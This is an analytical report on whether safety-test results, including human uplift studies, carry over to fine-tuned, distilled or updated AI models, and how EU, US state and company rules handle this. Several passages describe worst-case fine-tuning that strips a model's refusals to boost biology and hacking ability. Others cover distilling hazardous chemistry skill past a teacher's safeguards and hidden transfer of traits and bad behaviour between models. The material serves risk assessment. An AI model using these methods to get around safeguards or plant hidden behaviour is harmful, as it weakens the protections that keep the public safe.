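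The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and compared both with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High:

| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology tasks, with a web browser | 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a browser and programming tools |
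| Effect | Large gains, mostly from answering instead of refusing and from the browser | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Main remaining weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Managing time, using tools and giving up too soon |

On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned biology version scored above OpenAI's approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. The released model already had much of the knowledge, so the difference between the two scores overstates how much knowledge fine-tuning added.

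After reviewing these tests, OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even with this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The same finding should cover milder variants. Write $M$ for the released model, $F$ for all the modifications an attacker could make, and $L$ for the level of concern. If the most dangerous modification keeps uplift $U$ below $L$, then so does every other:

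$$U(f(M))\ \le\ \max_{g\in F}U(g(M))\ <\ L \qquad\text{for every } f \text{ in } F$$

This saves an enormous amount of testing. A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss to answer customers' questions about insurance doesn't need its own biology assessment.

Nobody can calculate how dangerous the worst variant of a model could be. Testers try some modifications and keep the most dangerous result, which gives only a lower limit. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their tests may have fallen short. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several agents.

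Wallace and colleagues also considered whether an attacker could restore knowledge that OpenAI had kept out of gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in the first stage of the model's training. But after both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. This suggests that adding the missing data back wouldn't help much, but the researchers didn't try it, and they name it as a possible source of further gains.

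Better training methods can also make a worst-case test outdated. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in September 2024, solved 8 of 30 problems from a difficult mathematics competition. By the end of January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had trained it on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model and found a way to make it think for longer, after which it solved 17. Anyone who had established a worst case for Qwen2.5 in the autumn would have had to redo it, even though the downloadable weights had not changed.

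A worst case also assumes a particular attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time before they test. Others could then see when the assumption no longer holds. For example, if the training that OpenAI priced at a million dollars becomes ten times cheaper, many more people will be able to do it, and those with a million dollars will be able to do something worse.

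The bound for gpt-oss can also be linked, loosely, to a human study. Participants in Active Site's trial used o3, and the biology version of gpt-oss was mostly no better than o3 on OpenAI's tests and about equal to it on SecureBio's. But the participants also had other companies' models, and their o3 could still refuse requests. The trial's result was also imprecise, and it can't provide more reassurance about a variant of gpt-oss than it did about the models the participants used.

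OpenAI also considered marginal risk, meaning how much risk gpt-oss would add beyond that of models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open model scored at or near its level. This is a reasonable argument for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warn that risk could rise gradually over a series of releases justified this way, and they recommend considering absolute risk too.

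### What a distilled model learns

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Outsiders seldom have access to all of those probabilities, so they usually collect the teacher's written answers instead. If $x$ is a question and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to reduce

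$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Training a student model on a teacher's answers makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. It doesn't directly affect the student's answers on subjects that nobody asked the teacher about. Those answers still depend mostly on the student's earlier training.

Early models trained on a stronger model's answers copied its style more than its ability. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT, and human raters judged their output competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the training had closed little or none of the gap in ability between them and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. The models sounded like ChatGPT but were no more factually accurate than before, so they could do a novice more harm than good.

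Distillation became much more powerful once teachers began to write out their reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, together with six smaller students that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek's results for the teacher and three of the students were:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
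|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

All three students learned from the same teacher and the same examples, but their abilities differ greatly. On the easier mathematics test, even the smallest student scores fairly close to R1. On the science test, where guessing would score 25%, the smallest has only about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing, while the largest has four-fifths. Retaining facts seems to require a larger model than learning methods of reasoning does. A developer that used mathematics scores to judge how much biology a student had learned from its teacher could be badly wrong.

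These gains depended on the teacher. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems with automatic feedback instead of a teacher, it scored only 47% on the competition mathematics. But a student also draws on its earlier training. The 1,000 solutions used for Qwen2.5-32B can't have contained much new mathematics, so they probably taught the model to better use the mathematics it had already learned.

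A teacher model's safeguards don't stop dangerous ability from reaching a student model trained on its answers. In January 2026, Jackson Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. The students then did better on hazardous chemistry tasks, closing about 40% of the gap between their original performance and that of an unrestricted frontier model. The safeguards had worked as intended, because no single answer was dangerous.

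Reading every training example may not reveal what a student model will learn. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also developed a preference for owls, but only if both models had started from the same or closely matched weights. The researchers showed this transfer for preferences and bad behavior, but it is unknown whether laboratory knowledge could pass in the same way.

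### Is the teacher an upper bound?

Every student in the table scored below R1 on all three tests. If a human study had cleared R1, it would have been reasonable, as far as ability goes, to apply the result to these students. That inference depends on the student starting out weaker than the teacher at everything relevant, learning from that teacher alone, and getting no further training or better tools.

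When one model is trained on another's outputs, the student can outperform the teacher if the student was more capable to begin with. In 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 regularly outperformed that model because it already had the relevant capabilities and didn't copy all of the mistakes in the labels. Distilling a small chemistry model into a large general one may likewise produce a model that is better at chemistry than either original model.

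Further training can also raise a student's ability. In February 2025, researchers trained DeepSeek's smallest student on mathematics problems and raised its score on the competition test from about 29% to 43%. That was still well below R1's score, but the method doesn't limit a student to its teacher's level, because the feedback came from correct answers rather than from R1.

The bound can fail without any further training if the student has several teachers. Suppose a task has two independent steps. Teacher A gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and teacher B's rates are reversed. Each teacher completes the task 36% of the time, but a student that learned each step from the better teacher would complete it 81% of the time. If the level of concern were 50%, the student would fail even though both teachers had passed.

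A teacher model that scores higher on tests doesn't necessarily produce a better student. The OpenThoughts project, which studied how to build training data for reasoning models, found in 2025 that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 although it scored lower on the project's target tests. Teachers' scores are therefore not a safe way to rank their students. The student needs its own tests, and the teacher's scores are useful mainly for checking whether the student's results look plausible.

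### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training. Maier (2026) also notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base. The version number rose by only 0.1, and Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. From these facts alone, one might have expected the new model to be about as good at hacking as the old one, or worse.

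Moonshot has an in-house test in which models exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points that the rest of the new training had added. Exploiting a flaw takes general programming skill and persistence, and Moonshot had trained the model heavily in both. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that gpt-oss's failures at hacking came mostly from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles barely helped, and a worst-case test built around such puzzles would have missed the larger gains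 possible from general training.

Filtering can work better than this if it starts early enough. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that excluded material about biological threats. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, though they could still use the information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Moonshot, by contrast, started from K3, which had presumably already learned a good deal about hacking. A filter's effect depends on when the developer applies it, how much it removes and whether the ability needs that material at all, so each filter needs its own test.

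Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and the cut brought the score below DeepSeek's. But 90.5% is the better starting figure for estimating the worst plausible variant, because Moonshot has shown that the same base can reach it, and people who download the weights can try to train the missing skill back in. They may fall short of that figure or exceed it.

### Models built by someone else

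Outsiders who fine-tune an open-weight model have the original, so they can run both versions on the same public tests. They usually lack the developer's private tests, which are often the most informative because no model has been trained on the answers. They also lack the records of any human study, and the model its participants used may no longer be available.

Human studies are more likely to have used a leading closed model than the open one that someone has just fine-tuned. A small company that adapts gpt-oss for biologists would need to link its variant to OpenAI's worst-case version, that version to o3, and o3 to the group of models in Active Site's trial. If each link had a standard error of 0.10 on the logarithm of the uplift ratio, the combined standard error would be about 0.17. Allowing for this error at the usual one-sided 95% level would take up 0.28 of the 0.33 available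 in the invented example, before counting any uncertainty in the trial.

The original developer can do the most about the first link. If it publishes its worst-case scores along with the amount of training, kinds of data and tools used to reach them, a company downstream can check whether its own changes stay within those limits. A variant trained on a few thousand customer emails plainly would, but one trained on a large unpublished collection of laboratory records might not, and its maker would then need new biology tests regardless of what OpenAI had found.

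A company that distills a closed model through its public service can't turn off the teacher's safeguards to measure what the teacher can do, and the version it distilled may become unavailable. If it also trained the student on other models' answers, no single earlier result applies to the student. The company can still test the student directly and look for a stronger model that already has human test results. If it finds none, it has no human result to reuse.

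## What do company policies and laws accept today?

None of the main laws and company policies on advanced AI requires a human uplift study, so a company can usually release a model without a human result to reuse. These laws and policies do set rules on when a new version needs new tests and how much old evidence a company can reuse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the rule closest to a bioequivalence test.

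### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks, meaning the models could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A company can show it meets these duties by following a voluntary code written by independent experts. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI aren't listed, but the Act applies to any company that offers such models in the EU.

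The rule on similar models comes from the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company compares its new model with a "safe reference model", and the new one counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
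3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and it has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The benchmarks must be state of the art, and the company must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on biological weapons risk but not on hacking risk.

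If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release or publish a summary of its safety report. It also doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access after release, which would otherwise include the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. The company still has to run its own tests and explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, why the model qualifies.

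A reference model must meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025, or the company has put it through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported this to the AI Office. Second, the company must know the model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it or has the weights and everything else needed for a full assessment. A company that distilled a rival's closed model did not build that model and lacks this access, so it could hardly use it as a reference. Third, the company must have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

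Neither way requires a human study. The Code lists human uplift studies as one example of an evaluation method, along with question sets and benchmarks, and a company can complete the full assessment without one. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 were early enough to qualify by date, although Active Site's trial of them was still running when the Code came out. A company can therefore use benchmark similarity to link a new model to a reference model that nobody has tested on people.

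### Are the conditions strict enough?

The conditions work best for a successor that is clearly weaker than its reference model. The reference model's results then serve as an upper bound for the successor, as Anthropic argued for Sonnet 5. In that case, waiving outside evaluation seems reasonable if benchmarks cover the relevant abilities and the reference model's own assessment was sound.

Whether results can be applied to a successor that is about equal or slightly better depends largely on the phrase "within a negligible margin of error". Some allowance is necessary, because even an exact copy of the reference model would score slightly higher on some tests by chance. But the margin of error is larger on smaller tests, so a company that tested less would find similarity more easily. If both models have a true score of 60%, the difference between their measured scores on a 50-question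 test has a standard error of about 10 points, and a company could dismiss a 10-point rise as measurement error. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Drug regulators avoid this flaw by using equivalence tests.

The requirement for a safety margin supports a stricter reading, in which the company has to show that even the upper limit of the rise is negligible. If negligible meant two points, and the two models got the same score, the company would need about 3,200 questions. It would need only about 270 if it gave both models the same questions and 4% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The Code doesn't give a number for a negligible error, a minor gain or a wide enough margin, so two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

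Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scored below Sonnet 3.7 on three of the four automated biology tests compared earlier. It scored higher only on the long virology tasks, which matched the result of the human trial. Because the Code's second condition includes the word "all", that one result should have been enough to stop Anthropic from treating Sonnet 4 as similarly safe based on its scores. But the company decides which benchmarks are relevant, and if it had left out the long tasks, the three remaining results would all have supported treating Sonnet 4 as similarly safe.

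The third condition matters most when the reference model is capable but has good safeguards. The company may have judged the risk acceptable only because of those safeguards, and a successor with the same scores and weaker safeguards would be more dangerous. The Code covers this by listing safeguards among the differences to check. But it holds the company only to differences the company knows about, and a company that wants to qualify has little reason to look for more.

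The Code also offers some protection against drift. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that qualified as similar has skipped parts of it. If this rules out similar models as references, every comparison goes back to a fully assessed model, and small gains can't accumulate unnoticed. But the Code doesn't expressly forbid a company from using one similar model as the reference for the next, and a company could argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions is still complete.

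If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped. This lets the company keep its exemption for a long time after the reason for it is gone.

METR's (2025) example framework, which any company can copy, has a separate section on similar models, so companies may well use its rule for them routinely. Outsiders might not notice, because a company that uses the rule for a model is also excused from publishing the summary.

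### Updates to a model already on the market

The Code has a second set of rules for changes to an existing model. The company must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues list further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new uses and serious incidents as examples. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

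One example on the list is a development that undermines the "external validity" of past tests, meaning how well their results apply outside the tests. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the cloning task is arguably such a development for any company that relied on Active Site's trial. The company must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would make its safety argument fail, a little like the change plans for medical devices.

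The six-monthly update is the closest thing to an expiry date for test results. But a company can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. METR's trials with software developers suggest that a result can go out of date even when the model stays the same, because people and their tools improve. The first exception doesn't account for this. The company must still update if its safety argument fails, but someone there would have to notice the failure.

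### When a modified model counts as a new one

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI explain who is responsible for a modified model. If the original developer keeps training a model after the first, largest stage, the Commission treats the result as the same model, whatever its version number. Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore probably count as the same model as Kimi K3, despite its large gain in hacking ability. The developer would still have to update its safety report because of that gain.

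If another company makes the changes, it becomes the provider of a new model when

$$\frac{\text{computing power used for the modification}}{\text{computing power used to train the original}}>\frac{1}{3}$$

A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed one instead. For a model with systemic risk, the fixed figure is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$. At the time, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit.

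The compute limit is a poor guide to whether an old test result still applies. Training Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions more than doubled its score in competition mathematics, and used well under a hundred-thousandth of the model's original training compute. Removing a model's refusals can take even less. A modifier can therefore make a model far more dangerous without becoming its provider. The Code partly addresses this danger by requiring the original developer to test its safeguards against fine-tuning attacks, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

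California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts as one.

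New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would have cost far less. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act close to California's law, including its requirement that companies report on new and substantially modified models. Both states regulate what companies disclose but don't specify which tests they must repeat.

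### Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic used to have a numerical rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. Either of two things was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in risky subjects by an amount equal to at least a fourfold rise in effective compute. That is the improvement one would expect from training the earlier model with four times the computing power.
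- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured this by the calendar because it had no better measure.

Below both limits, "no further testing is necessary", though the executive in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment.

This rule compared each new model with the last fully tested one. If each release raised effective compute 1.5-fold, the third would have 3.4 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, and the fourth would have 5.1 times, which would trigger new testing. If each release were compared only with its predecessor, none would ever reach the fourfold limit. That limit was still generous. In an illustration in its 2026 policy, Anthropic assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually come first.

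Until October 2024, the interval between Anthropic's rounds of testing was three months. Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished one round three days late and extended the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether the limits had been reached. The critique preferred a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

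In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the fourfold limit. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company offers to the public and some it uses only internally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that these reports go further than the safety reports released with each model, because they assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic may analyze similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

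Between risk reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". A safety report released with a model counts as a public analysis, so a series of small improvements, each released with such a report, may never trigger the requirement, even if the total improvement is large. This matters for models like Opus 5.5, which was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5.1 in AI research. Such improvements can add up for only a few months before the next regular risk report, but that report can repeat an old conclusion without new evidence from people.

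Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review. For other reports, Anthropic describes outside review as a practice it is working toward.

### OpenAI's two speeds

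OpenAI's main safety policy, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, explains that more frequent releases require tests that can keep up. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated tests for this purpose, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. The *Preparedness Framework* covers every new frontier model, as well as incremental updates and distilled models if their abilities rise unexpectedly and significantly.

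OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU code and California's law, describes how the company uses the two kinds of tests together. Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous ability. It sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached a new risk level. It can then add slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, or expensive studies by outside organizations. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

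This approach doesn't need a reference model because the company compares each score with a fixed level. Small gains can't accumulate unnoticed as long as that level stays the same and the test doesn't saturate. But a level on an automated test means little until someone has checked it against what people can do. The slower studies could provide that check, but the framework doesn't schedule them or require a human study at any particular score. OpenAI listed none for GPT-Rosalind-6, for example.

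OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for comparison, which few uplift studies do. Its middle risk level for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons similarly compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents each model from looking harmless just because it is compared with last year's. It also makes the threshold hard to test directly, because people recruited for a control group in 2026 can't forget what they have learned from AI since the baseline year.

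### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also gave numbers for when to retest. The company aimed to do so after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The current version, 3.1, gives neither number.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company, though some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt. A later version needs another assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes these could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

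To check the first point, Google DeepMind compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which is a sound reference. It compares the models' origin, size, input types (such as text or images) and general benchmark scores. General benchmarks can easily miss a specialized gain, such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5's improvement in laboratory troubleshooting. The company may also run light versions of its more targeted tests, but the framework doesn't require this for every update.

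The targeted tests are called early warning evaluations. They estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level, the point at which it could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold below that level, low enough that a model should trigger the alert before it can become dangerous between two assessments. In an invented example, the critical level corresponds to a score of 80, scores rise by 3 points a month and the next assessment is four months away. The alert threshold should then be at most

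$$80-3\times4=68$$

If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the company has to lower the threshold to 56 or test more often. Google DeepMind mentions both responses.

An alert threshold is a good way to decide when to start a human study, because it allows for the time the study takes. If a study took 14 months, the threshold in this example would have to be 38, which current models might already exceed on many tests. But reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Google DeepMind to run such a study. The company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and makes a response plan. If it concludes that the model is still far from that level, the plan can include changing the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the new version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

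### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers new tests or reports | Accepted evidence of similarity | Stated margin | Fixed reference model | Do results expire? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A new model, or a change that undermines the safety argument | Benchmarks, risk scenarios, known differences | In words only | Mostly; it must be fully assessed or predate the Code | Six-monthly updates, with exceptions | AI Office; outside evaluators unless exempt |
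| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Automated tests in risky subjects | Yes, fourfold | Yes, the last fully tested model | After six months | Company, with outside feedback |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Company's reasons for grouping models | No | No, any publicly analyzed model counts | New report within six months | Company; outside review in some cases |
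| OpenAI | Release of a covered model | Automated scores below preset levels | Levels set, but no margin between models | None needed | No date | Company, sometimes with outside testers |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain that could undermine the safety argument | Origin, size, input types, general benchmarks, sometimes targeted tests | In words only | Yes, the last fully assessed version | No date | Company, with outside experts as needed |
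| California and New York | A new or substantially modified frontier model (report only) | Left to the developer | No | No | No date for test results | State authorities; the public can read the reports |
| Commission guidelines | Modification by another company above the compute limit | None; only compute counts | One third of original compute | The original model | No | AI Office |

Only two of the rules in the table set a numerical limit on how much a model may change. Anthropic has abandoned one of them, and the other uses a measure that is a poor indicator of danger. None of the rules specifies how long human safety-test results remain valid.

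### How light should the rules be?

Most updates probably don't change how much a model could help someone build a weapon. If a company released ten versions a year and had to repeat Active Site's trial for each, it would have to recruit 1,530 new novices and the staff to supervise them, which would be harder than paying for the trials.

Delaying updates can also make people less safe. A rule that required a new human study for every change in the weights would have delayed OpenAI's 2025 improvement in GPT-5's replies to people in distress by months, because of a risk that the update almost certainly didn't affect. Such a rule would also discourage companies from fixing weak refusals quickly. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests that frequent mandatory testing makes the tests worse, because the people who run them have no time to improve them.

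These are good reasons not to require a human study for every release, but weaker reasons to let the company selling the model decide what counts as a small change. Words such as "negligible", "material" and "significantly" are easy to stretch when a release date is near, and a company could state a number instead without running any more trials. Effective compute was a crude measure, but outsiders could at least have asked Anthropic whether a model had exceeded the limit, which is a clearer question than whether it is "significantly more capable".

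Light rules also rely on automated tests to reveal dangerous changes, but there is little evidence from human studies that they would. Exempting similar models from outside evaluation makes it harder to build the kind of record the FDA had when it proposed relaxing its rules for biosimilars.

Random checks of exempted models would help. If 10% of these models were materially riskier than their reference models, thoroughly checking 30 at random would find at least one of the riskier models about 96% of the time. The AI Office could start with a few checks, since the AI Act allows it to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
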